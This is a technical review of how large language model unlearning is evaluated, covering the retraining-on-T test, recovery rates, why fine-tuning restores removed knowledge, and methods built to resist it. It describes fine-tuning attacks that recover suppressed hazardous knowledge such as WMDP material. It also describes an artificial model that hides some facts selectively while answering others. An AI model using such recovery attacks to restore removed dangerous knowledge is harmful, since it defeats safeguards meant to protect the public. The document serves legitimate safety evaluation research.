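*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* shows that a fine-tuning test can easily mislead. Feng, Xu and colleagues compiled 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the TOFU authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it could not have known anything about these authors, yet its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly.

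Part of the gain may come from practice with the format or from patterns in how the questions were written. Each author has ten questions, so the model may also have trained on other questions about the same people. Without a control for comparison, an evaluator who saw this rise in an unlearned model would probably have mistaken it for recovered knowledge.

In other cases, the training data is too small to explain the gain. Feng, Xu and colleagues cite a test of a Zephyr-7B model that had unlearned the WMDP biology material with RMU. Training on five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. The model answered more than 400 additional questions correctly, far more than it could have learned from five examples.

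They recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add to the model. There is no agreed way to measure the added information, and they estimate it by counting bits or by looking for improvement in a model that never had the knowledge.

### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger also give a formal definition of removal. Let Y be the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, treated as equally likely to be 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the original model's weights, which may depend on Y, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method U has fully removed the fact if

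$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In this example it lies between 0 and 1. Zero means even someone with the weights and unlimited computing power could only guess the year.

If someone can read the year from the weights with accuracy a, the mutual information is at least

$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

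This is 0 bits at an accuracy of 50%, about 0.53 at 90% and 1 at 100%. High accuracy therefore proves that the weights contain the information. Accuracy near 50% is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a better way of reading the weights might find it.

The definition works only for facts that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge about the WHO is enough to rule out 1648 as its founding year, even if the model never learned the date. To remove a guessable fact completely, a method would also have to remove the knowledge that makes it guessable, some of which the model should keep.

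### Retraining on T

Nobody can rerun history with a different founding year, so Deeb and Roger use many independent facts instead. Their test is called retraining on T, or RTT:

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another.
2. Divide them into a training part, T, and a validation part, V.
3. Make the model unlearn both parts.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
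5. Test it on V.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the original model for comparison.

Suppression often affects T and V in the same way, so retraining a model to answer questions about T can also restore its answers about V. If unlearning has removed the facts in V, training on T can't restore them, because T contains no information about them. Keeping information about V out of T is a stricter condition than the one Hu and colleagues used, which was that the later training text must not directly reveal the answers. It also lets the evaluator train on hundreds of facts without teaching the model the ones in the test.

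Deeb and Roger treat the test as a contest between a developer and someone trying to recover the facts:

$$U^* = \arg\min_{U}\; \max_{A}\; \mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(A_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\big)\right]$$

The developer applies U to all the facts. An attacker then uses the weights and the facts in T to choose the most effective attack, A. The score is the model's accuracy on V after the attack, averaged over different ways of dividing the facts into T and V. The best unlearning method, U*, makes this score as low as possible. RTT is one possible attack, so a model that scores low after RTT might score higher after a better attack.

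### Four sets of facts

Deeb and Roger used four datasets, each divided into five parts of 157 facts. In each run, four parts (628 facts) served as T and one as V.

| Dataset | Content | Source of the knowledge | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Exam questions in ten subject groups | Pretraining | Five of the ten groups |
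| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP questions with little overlap | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of people with random names | Fine-tuning | Some MMLU groups |

One question in the Years dataset asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 as the options. A model can't work out the answer, 1975, from another fact such as the release date of Pac-Man. For MMLU, T and V consist of whole subject groups, because questions within a group may share information.

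WMDP took the most work. Deeb and Roger removed questions that test a skill with a fixed template, then dropped any question too similar to another, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and computer-security questions. The filter was deliberately strict, and most of the questions it discarded were acceptable. An evaluator who builds a set like this should expect to lose a large share of the questions.

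The unlearning used plain sentences, while RTT and the final test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass just by making the model fail at one format. The main model was Llama-3-8B.

### Training settings and uncertainty

For each model, Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, doubling each time. They trained for six epochs, tested the model after each epoch and kept the best score. They did this with two choices of V and averaged the results.

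The two choices give 314 test questions. The margin of error is largest when the true accuracy is 50%:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{314}} \approx 0.055$$

Each accuracy is therefore uncertain by up to about 5.5 percentage points. With only one V of 157 questions, the uncertainty would be 7.8 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 1,070 questions.

This margin accounts only for the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. Picking the best of 36 combinations of learning rate and epoch also raises the score a little. Running the same search on the original model doesn't fully cancel this effect, because a model near chance has more room to benefit from luck than one near 100%.

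### Results for knowledge from pretraining

Deeb and Roger tested RMU, GradDiff and a method called RIA (random incorrect answer), which trains the model on sentences that state each of the wrong options as fact. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5% of the original model's. They then computed the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on } V \text{ after RTT}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on } V \text{ after RTT}}$$

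For all three methods, the recovery rate was above 88% on the three datasets that test knowledge from pretraining. RMU and GradDiff had lowered accuracy considerably before RTT, and RIA had lowered it less.

On Years, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but RTT still restored much of the accuracy on the forgotten dates. RTT also recovered most of the lost accuracy in a version of Zephyr-7B to which RMU's developers had applied the method themselves, so poor use of RMU is unlikely to explain the result.

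### Results for birthdays added by fine-tuning

On Random Birthdays, RTT again recovered much of the accuracy after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% for GradDiff and RIA. This was the only dataset on which any method seemed to remove most of the information.

An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, that RTT recovered the information. In that version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and this reversed the result for two of the three methods, GradDiff and RIA. Because a few faulty entries can change the result, it is worth checking a set of facts for duplicates and contradictions before using it.

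The birthdays also allow a control that the other datasets don't. Deeb and Roger ran RTT on a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. With 157 questions, a guessing model would score that high about one time in twenty, so chance could explain 31.2% as the best result of a search. Training on T evidently taught the model little or nothing about V. No comparable model lacks the facts in Years or MMLU, so for those datasets the evaluator has to judge, without this control, whether the facts are independent.

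### Correcting the recovery rate for guessing

The recovery rate can overstate how much knowledge remains, because a model without the knowledge still gets some answers right by chance. Suppose the original model scores 60% on V after RTT and the questions have four options. If unlearning has removed everything, the unlearned model will score about 25%, and the recovery rate will be 25/60, or about 42%. A reader could easily conclude that almost half the knowledge is still there.

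Subtracting the chance score c from both accuracies fixes this:

$$\text{corrected recovery rate} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - c}{A_{\text{original}} - c}$$

Both accuracies are measured after RTT. With the correction, a model that only guesses scores 0%, and one that matches the original model scores 100%. The table shows how much the correction changes the score at different levels of original accuracy, for questions with four options.

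| Original model after RTT | Raw rate if nothing is left | Corrected value of a raw rate of 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% |
| 60% | 42% | 79% |
| 80% | 31% | 83% |
| 100% | 25% | 84% |

The main finding holds after the correction, because even the lowest figure means that RTT recovered about three quarters of the knowledge. The correction also clarifies the birthday results. If the original model scored 98% after RTT, a raw rate of 35% would correspond to an accuracy of about 34% and a corrected rate of about 13%. Using the control's 31.2% instead of chance would reduce the corrected rate to about 5%, which could easily be noise.

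Where such a control exists, it is the better baseline. It had the same training and the same search for the best score, so its score includes any gains from practice or luck. The formula then becomes the excess share used earlier for MUSE, with the untaught model replacing the retrained one.

The corrected rate is also less precise than it looks. If the original model scores 60%, an error of 5.5 points in the unlearned model's accuracy changes the corrected rate by 16 percentage points. A ten-point difference between two methods could therefore be due to measurement error alone.

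### What this implies for TOFU and MUSE

TOFU and MUSE also add their knowledge by fine-tuning, which *PULSE* (2025) criticises as a gap in both benchmarks. If the birthday result holds more widely, passing these benchmarks is weaker evidence of unlearning than it seems. Deeb and Roger suspect that the changes made by fine-tuning are fairly superficial and easy to reverse. They recommend testing on knowledge from pretraining, but note that they have only one dataset of fine-tuned facts.

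Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, using two models that handle images and text. They fine-tuned the models on invented identities and landmarks, then applied NPO with the same settings to this material and to real faces and landmarks learned in pretraining. In both models, performance on the fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply in the first epoch, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly.

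Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. A developer can undo fine-tuning without losing other knowledge by restoring the earlier weights. No such earlier version exists for knowledge from pretraining, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, a model can't forget it without losing some other knowledge. But the argument about fine-tuning shows only that a perfect solution exists, and unlearning methods may not find it.

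In both studies, the fine-tuned facts were invented and the pretraining facts were mostly real, so it is hard to tell whether the training stage or the kind of fact mattered. A random birthday has no connection to anything else the model knows, which could make it easier to remove. MUSE News adds real news by fine-tuning, and NPO's unlearning there did not survive training on WinoGrande, so knowledge added by fine-tuning is not always easy to remove.

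For now, failing on TOFU or MUSE is stronger evidence than passing, because these benchmarks aren't unusually hard. If a method passes, an evaluator who cares about knowledge from pretraining should repeat the test on a set like Years before trusting the result.

### A stress test with knowledge known to be there

RTT works by undoing a general tendency to withhold answers. It might miss knowledge if the model hides some facts selectively and freely gives others of the same kind. Deeb and Roger built such a model to find out:

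1. They fine-tuned a model on random birthdays but allowed only the first half of its layers to change. It reached 98% accuracy.
2. They froze those layers and used GradDiff on the second half to make the model unlearn some of the birthdays. The retain set consisted of other random birthdays, so the model could not just stop answering questions of this kind.
3. They ran RTT.

After the second step, the model got 35% of the forgotten birthdays right and 82% of those it was supposed to keep. The layers that had learned the birthdays hadn't changed, so the information was still there. RTT raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%, about the same as accuracy on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep.

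This is good evidence that RTT can expose selective hiding, but the case is artificial. The unlearning worked only after an extensive search for settings and several attempts, while RTT succeeded without repeated tries. Other forms of hiding may be harder to undo.

### Where RTT stops working

Deeb and Roger describe one way RTT could miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact with a separate mechanism, perhaps in a different layer, training on the facts in T would undo only the mechanisms for those facts. Accuracy on V would stay low even though the weights still contained the answers.

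Some methods also try to make fine-tuning difficult, so testing them with RTT requires searching more settings. For RepNoise, one such method, Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates and run lengths before the unlearned model's accuracy matched that of the original model after the same training. A low score on V is therefore convincing only to the extent that the search was thorough.

The test format also affects the result. When Feng, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions returned to its original level if they took the most probable letter as the answer. It did not recover in the same way if they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, especially for NPO. Deeb and Roger ran RTT with multiple-choice questions, so an evaluator should test V in a second format. A model that recovers only when scored by letter has probably kept some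 information but may not be able to use it in a written answer.

RTT's largest restriction is that it requires independent facts. It suits dates, birthdays and other details that a person would have to look up, but not a capability such as coding, because practice on some problems teaches skills that help with the rest. Improvement on V could then be new learning, and no way of dividing the problems would fully prevent this. Later papers have used RTT where it fits, including *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) starts from the finding that relearning some forgotten facts can bring back others.

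### Matched controls for knowledge that can't be divided

When the facts aren't independent, the evaluator can give the same training to the unlearned model and a model that never saw the forget set, then compare how fast they learn. Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed has no reliable baseline, since nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. The model that never saw the forget set provides this baseline.

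In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built such models for two capabilities. In one experiment, a 100-million-parameter model learned English and Korean from a billion tokens each and was then meant to forget Korean. The control, which they call an oracle, learned only from the English text. In the other experiment, the model was meant to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

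They then trained the full model to give the same output probabilities as the oracle, on both the retain set and the forget set, until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its behaviour, the full model had unlearned nearly perfectly. But when they trained both models on the forget set for 500 steps, the full model relearned the lost capability much faster than the oracle learned it, at every learning rate they tried.

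A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the oracle in the same way. It relearned at about the oracle's speed, so the head start must have come from what remained in the full model's original weights, not from the matching procedure. A model can therefore match the retrained model's answers almost exactly and still fail the definition of removal.

The comparison doesn't show what remained. A model that once knew Korean may have kept thousands of words, or only some general features that make Korean easier to learn. RTT is more specific, because a correct answer about an independent fact shows that the model kept that fact. The oracle also takes a lot of compute to train. Lee, Foote and colleagues could train one because their models were small, but hardly anyone could pretrain a second large model just to test the first.

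Other recent studies use the same kind of control on a smaller scale. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), each model unlearns 10% of the data and then trains on a random tenth of that forget set. The retrained model trains on the same sample, and its extraction strength stays low throughout, so it learns little from the sample that it could recite. Under these conditions, a large rise in an unlearned model's extraction strength is good evidence that it retained knowledge. The relearning score in *OpenUnlearning* and Yoon and colleagues' experiment with full names use the same control.

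A control can also reveal when a model recovers too little. *UNO* (2025) tests image generators by training them for 50 steps on 20 examples of what they had unlearned. Every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained control on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, but less on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Unlearning had probably made it harder for the MNIST models to learn or draw the digit, so their lower recovery doesn't mean that they had forgotten more than a model that had never seen it.

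### Whether removal is necessary

Deeb and Roger accept that removal may be a stricter standard than safety requires, because dangerous knowledge left in the weights may not matter if nobody can extract it in practice. They still argue for this standard because an evaluator can't try every possible prompt, and claims that a model resists extraction have often turned out too optimistic. A test for removal covers many forms of access at once, including ones nobody has thought of.

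This matters most for published weights, because the developer can't withdraw them and people can keep looking for better recovery methods for years. Deeb and Roger ask developers to say whether an unlearning method is meant to remove knowledge or only to make it harder to reach, so that others know which test it has to pass.

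## Why fine-tuning undoes unlearning, and how resistant methods score

Retraining on T shows that unlearning often leaves facts in the weights. Researchers have proposed three explanations for why so little training can bring them back. Unlearning may leave the model at a point where small weight changes reverse it. It may move the weights in a direction that ordinary training reverses. Or it may mainly alter features of the model's activations that later training soon restores. Each explanation has a corresponding method built to resist fine-tuning, so the methods' results are also evidence about the explanations. Separately, similar sentence structure seems to affect which training texts restore the most.

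### Sharp minima

Unlearning lowers the forget loss, and later training can raise it again. How quickly it rises depends on how steep the loss is around the weights unlearning reaches. For example, a model with a single weight w and a forget loss of 100w² has a sharp minimum at w = 0. If unlearning brings w to 0, a later shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 1. With a forget loss of w², the minimum is flatter, and the same shift raises the loss by only 0.01.

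Fan, Jia and colleagues look for flat minima with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that other researchers developed to help models generalise. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta;\, D_f)\right] + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta;\, D_r)$$

Here δ is a change to the weights and ρ is the greatest length it may have. The inner part finds the small change that does the most damage to the unlearning, and the outer part trains the model to keep forgetting in spite of it. Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates it at each training step:

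1. Compute the gradient of the forget loss, which points in the direction of steepest increase.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in that direction.
3. Compute the forget gradient at the new point, go back to the old weights and use that gradient for the update.

This is roughly the same as minimising the forget loss plus ρ times the length of its gradient, so the method penalises steepness. Fan, Jia and colleagues set ρ to 0.01, and found that 0.001 gave little protection while 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

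The table shows forget quality, measured as error rate, on the WMDP biology questions for Zephyr-7B before and after relearning on samples from the forget set. Randomized smoothing averages the forget loss over random changes to the model's weights instead of searching for the worst change. Weight averaging combines several versions of the model saved during training.

| Method | Before | 20 samples, one pass | 60 samples, one pass | 20 samples, three passes |
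|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| NPO with randomized smoothing | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| NPO with weight averaging | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The original model's error rate is about 0.36, so fine-tuning on 60 samples undid plain NPO almost completely. With SAM, the error rate was still 87% of the way from the original model's rate to chance after 20 samples, but only 23% of the way after 60.

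The last two columns both use 60 training examples in total, but the SAM model lost much more when all 60 were different. A test that repeats a few texts can therefore make a method look more resistant than it is.

These models had also lost a good deal of general ability. NPO scored 0.44 on MMLU and NPO with SAM scored 0.42, while Wang and colleagues measured 0.58 for the original model.

To support the explanation, Fan, Jia and colleagues shifted each model's weights along two random directions and plotted the prediction loss on the forget set. The loss surface was steep around the NPO model and much flatter around the SAM model. This fits, but fine-tuning doesn't move weights in random directions, so the plots are weak evidence about the path that relearning takes.

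Adversarial prompts considerably reduced plain NPO's forget quality, and SAM also protected the model against these. Plain NPO barely changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, while SAM changed those as well.

SAM protects less well against longer fine-tuning. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, NPO with SAM lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the WMDP computer-security questions (WMDP-Cyber) from 57.6% to 27.7%, but RTT with 100 passes over the training facts brought it back to 57.7%. A flat region of radius ρ helps only while the weights stay close to it. Sharpness is therefore a plausible reason for very fast recovery, but flattening the minimum doesn't remove the knowledge.

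### Opposed directions in weight space

Wang and colleagues explain recovery with task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before some training. If θₒ is the original model and θᵤ the unlearned one, the unlearning vector is θᵤ − θₒ. The angle between two such vectors shows whether the two kinds of training push the weights the same way:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

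The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Wang and colleagues compared NPO with and without invariance regularization on WMDP:

| Vectors compared | NPO | Regularized NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, and fine-tuning of the original model | −0.92 | −0.64 |
| Fine-tuning after unlearning, and unlearning | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning after unlearning, and fine-tuning of the original model | 0.16 | 0.36 |

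The middle row is the main evidence. Fine-tuning after plain NPO moves the weights partly back along the path unlearning took, but after regularized NPO it moves them almost at a right angle to that path, which leaves the unlearning in place.

How much fine-tuning undoes also depends on how far it moves the weights, which the cosines don't measure. At a cosine of −0.41, a fine-tuning vector half as long as the unlearning vector would reverse about 21% of the weight change from unlearning, and one twice as long would reverse 82%.

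The last row also counts against the explanation. The regularized model aligns more closely with the ordinary fine-tuning direction (0.36 versus 0.16), which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign that the unlearning is being undone. The −0.92 is puzzling too, because the same paper describes the task vectors of GSM8K and WMDP as nearly perpendicular.

*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support. Wu, Wei and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B unlearn school science questions on biology, then chemistry, then physics. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.0% to 36.3%, then rose to 41.1% after the chemistry round and 44.7% after the physics round. The two later rounds restored about 30% of the lost accuracy, even though they were also unlearning rounds. In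 most layers, the gradients for the biology and chemistry rounds had negative cosine similarity, so the chemistry updates partly opposed the biology updates.

Wu and colleagues propose projecting the unwanted information out of the activations, a step they describe as irreversible. In a relearning test on related biology topics, their method ended at 38.3% accuracy, compared with at least 50.6% for the other methods. But the method trains only the added projection, which has about 100,000 parameters, so anyone with the weights could delete it unless the developer merges it into the rest of the model.

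### The invariance penalty

Invariance regularization adds a term to the usual unlearning loss ℓᵤ:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_u(\theta) + \gamma \left(\left.\frac{\partial\, \ell(w \cdot f_\theta;\, D)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

D is a fine-tuning dataset such as GSM8K, f_θ stands for the model's output scores, and w is a hypothetical scalar that multiplies those scores and leaves them unchanged at w = 1. The derivative shows whether scaling the scores slightly up or down would lower the loss on D, and the penalty pushes this derivative towards zero. The idea is that fine-tuning changes a model less if the model is already at a stationary point for the new task.

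A model can meet this condition and still have a lot to learn about the task. Suppose a model picks between two answers and always gives the answer it chooses a score of 2 and the other a score of 0, which is a confidence of 88%. The derivative is −0.24 when the chosen answer is right and 1.76 when it is wrong, so the average is zero if the model is right 88% of the time. The penalty therefore disappears once the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

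The penalty works better in practice than this suggests. With GSM8K as D, it raised RMU's robust accuracy on Zephyr-7B from 0.42 to 0.65. Using the forget set as D gave less protection. Wang and colleagues point out that the two parts of the loss then conflict, because the unlearning loss lowers accuracy on the forget set and the penalty may raise it.

Anyone repeating the method will have to search for a suitable value of γ. Wang and colleagues report that values above 0.1 can weaken forgetting and that 0.05 was too small to protect the model, but their appendix gives a search range of 0.1 to 2.0.

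### Dominant components of the activations

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* traces the problem to the model's activations. At each layer, Llama-3.1-8B represents a token as 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these points vary most across the forget set, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A few of these directions, the dominant components, account for most of the variance, and many minor components account for the rest.

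The paper tracks the activations before unlearning (hₒ), after unlearning (hᵤ) and after relearning (hᵣ). Along each direction vₖ, it computes

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

The angle brackets mean the part of a change along vₖ. If unlearning moves an activation from 5 to 1 in that direction and relearning brings it back to 4.8, the ratio is 0.95.

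Unlearning with gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the change in the minor components. The pattern was the same for NPO, RMU and three other methods, for low-rank training, and for forget sets a quarter of the original size.

The paper also derives an approximate formula for the recovery after T training steps:

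$$\text{recovery ratio}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T}$$

σₖ² is the variance along the direction and c is a positive constant. Suppose cT = 3. A component with a variance of 1 has recovered by 95%, while one with a variance of 0.01 has recovered by only 3% and would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 95%. Dominant components vary in similar ways across many texts, so training on some forgotten texts also restores them for others.

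Every component would eventually recover by this formula alone. The paper adds that minor components encode details of individual texts, so the training signals along them largely cancel out and training on related text can't restore the missing values. Both arguments rely on a linear approximation that holds only for small weight changes, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the derivation.

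### Minor-component unlearning

The method based on this finding, minor-component unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the top few components before it computes the forget loss, so training can lower the loss only by changing the remaining components. The paper combines MCU with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking trains certain layers to produce outputs perpendicular to their original ones. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) filters the common components out of the weight updates.

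The table gives accuracy in per cent after unlearning and after RTT. Years is the set of questions about dates of 20th-century events.

| Method | Years | WMDP-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no RTT | 68.4 | 57.6 |
| NPO | 27.9 → 63.4 | 23.9 → 57.1 |
| RMU | 33.0 → 64.3 | 28.7 → 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 30.8 → 54.9 | 28.8 → 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 → 51.5 | 27.3 → 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.0 → 49.5 | 26.0 → 52.0 |
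| MLP Breaking + CIR | 32.7 → 39.4 | 20.2 → 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.6 → 36.9 | 26.2 → 28.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 30.9 | 25.9 → 31.6 |

On WMDP-Cyber, RMU's final score is about 91% of the way from chance to the original model's accuracy, while the last combination's score is about 20% of the way. That combination scored 64.7% on MMLU, against 65.1% for the original model, and its loss on ordinary Wikipedia text rose by only 0.1%, so general damage to the model doesn't explain its resistance.

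Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU to RMU or MLP Breaking alone lowered the WMDP-Cyber score after RTT by less than four points, while adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered it by almost 19 points. This result still partly supports the explanation, because CIR also avoids dominant components.

In a more direct check, the method removed the same number of components from different parts of the spectrum. On WMDP-Cyber, the score after RTT was 31.6% when it removed the top components, 36.9% when it removed a middle group and 37.6% when it removed random directions.

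The paper's main table lists MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU as the most resistant combination on WMDP-Cyber, but its appendix lists a lower score of 28.5% for the version with SAM. The version with MCU did better on Years and the WMDP biology questions. The held-out part of WMDP-Cyber has only about 40 questions, so a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. SAM failed completely when added to NPO but was among the best options when added to CIR.

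The three explanations may partly describe the same thing. Relearning changes the weights fastest in directions where the relearning loss curves steeply, and the paper suggests that CIR works by keeping unlearning's weight changes out of those directions. NPO's changes could lie mostly in those directions, which would make them quick to reverse and might also explain the negative cosines. This is still a guess, because nobody has yet measured sharpness, task vectors and components on the same models.

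### SAM and invariance under relearning

Wang and colleagues compared SAM and invariance regularization. They trained each unlearned Zephyr-7B model on 60 samples from the WMDP forget set for one epoch and measured forget quality (error rate) before and after.

| Method | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| NPO with invariance | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
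| RMU | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| RMU with SAM | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| RMU with invariance | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

RMU ended exactly at the original model's error rate. Fan, Jia and colleagues suggest that RMU is easy to undo because it trains only three of the model's layers, while relearning can change all of them.

SAM did better than invariance regularization in both cases, as their training would suggest. SAM prepares the model for weight changes that directly oppose the forgetting, whereas invariance regularization uses school mathematics problems and never simulates relearning.

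The size of SAM's advantage is uncertain. Fan, Jia and colleagues ran what looks like the same test, with the same model and number of samples, and NPO with SAM fell from 0.74 to 0.45. That loss of 0.29 compares with 0.02 in the table above, even though the two groups share three members. Their NPO models also differed considerably, since one had an error rate of 0.74 and an MMLU score of 0.44, and the other 0.52 and 0.57. Results for NPO with SAM evidently depend a lot on how strongly the developer applied the unlearning.

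### TAR and latent adversarial training

TAR (tampering attack resistance) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they recover less of the forgotten knowledge. This is slow because each update must account for the effect of several steps of later training. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead trains the model to keep forgetting while its activations are disturbed.

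Wang and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with NPO as the basis for all of them. The original model's robust accuracy is 0.29.

| Method | Forget quality before | Robust accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.61 | 15 |
| LAT | 0.72 | 0.64 | 21 |
| TAR | 0.72 | 0.70 | 7,442 |
| NPO with invariance | 0.73 | 0.70 | 118 |

TAR and invariance regularization tie, but TAR took more than five days and invariance regularization about two hours. For a company worried only about ordinary adaptation, invariance regularization is the better choice. The comparison used only unrelated tasks, so it doesn't show whether the two are equally good against deliberate recovery, which is the kind of tampering TAR was designed to withstand.

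LAT added only 0.03 to NPO's robust accuracy. Fan and colleagues combined LAT with RMU and found no consistent improvement under relearning or unrelated fine-tuning. They attribute this to "local robustness", where the model withstands the disturbances it was trained on but not other nearby changes. Their plots show an irregular forget loss around the LAT model and a smoother one around the TAR model.

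In the same study, SAM, invariance regularization and TAR improved resistance to both kinds of fine-tuning. But all three models scored 0.00 for entailment on written answers about the forget set, so part of this resistance may come from damaged output.

### Testing on what the method was not trained against

Evaluating TAR with the same kind of fine-tuning that it simulated measures how well the training worked, but someone trying to recover the knowledge can use another kind. Deeb and Roger note that the TAR paper reports a weakness to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family that includes LoRA. An evaluator who used only full fine-tuning would miss this weakness.

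An evaluator should therefore test each method against something other than what it simulated. For SAM, that means training long enough to move the weights well beyond ρ. For invariance regularization, it means relearning, and fine-tuning on unrelated tasks other than the one in the penalty. MCU was tested by training the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations, which the paper describes as strictly stronger than RTT. On WMDP-Cyber, however, this test brought the model with CIR and MCU to only 28.7% accuracy, while RTT brought it to 31.6%. A test aimed at a method's mechanism can be weaker than a general one, so evaluators should use it in addition to the standard tests.

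### The learning-rate search

RepNoise adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text. Deeb and Roger tested a protected model supplied by RepNoise's developers and overcame the protection only after trying many learning rates and run lengths, so a narrower search could have missed the weakness. They conclude that a sufficiently broad search can get around methods of this kind, although RepNoise is the only one they tested.

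Resistance can depend on the learning rate because a method may make the loss flat or misleading near the unlearned weights, so that small steps make little progress while larger steps move the model past that region. In the recovery formula above, the constant c also grows with the learning rate, so a rate ten times higher restores a given component in about a tenth of the steps, as long as training remains stable. A score measured at one learning rate and one run length may therefore not hold at others.

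This also applies to the best MCU results. Training ran for 100 passes on WMDP and 30 on Years, and the paper kept the highest smoothed score, which guards well against stopping too early. However, its description of the relearning protocol doesn't mention a search over learning rates, so the low scores after RTT are promising but not conclusive.

### Distillation after unlearning

All the methods so far adjust the original weights, which may still contain the knowledge. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues found that when the teacher has undergone unlearning, a student with random starting weights learns the teacher's desired behaviour but not the knowledge the teacher suppresses. This is because the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, which don't reveal that knowledge.

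Training a student from random weights is expensive, so they developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs):

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original model.
2. Make a copy and partly overwrite its weights with random noise.
3. Train the noisy copy to match the unlearned model's outputs.

Adding more noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but also more of the useful abilities, which the copy then takes longer to relearn. The developer can therefore make the model more robust by using more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% as much compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

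The comparison with retraining comes from small-scale language and arithmetic tasks. Lee, Foote and colleagues also report that UNDO makes unlearning more robust on WMDP, where there is no perfectly filtered model to compare it with. Even at 60% of the compute needed for retraining, UNDO takes more than is available to most people who want to unlearn something from a large model. It makes the most sense for a developer who already plans to distil the model, for example to produce a smaller version, because unlearning first adds comparatively little compute.

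### Filtering the pretraining data

The other strong baseline is to leave the material out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and repeat pretraining for a model that already exists. For a model that has yet to be trained, filtering is the only extra step.

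Filtering avoids all three problems described above because it leaves no knowledge for later training to restore. But a filter will miss some documents, the model may infer part of the missing material from what remains, and the developer has to know in advance what to exclude. Filtering also can't help with a deletion request that arrives after training.

A developer who has a filtered model can also use it as the matched control when testing how fast an unlearned model relearns the forget set.
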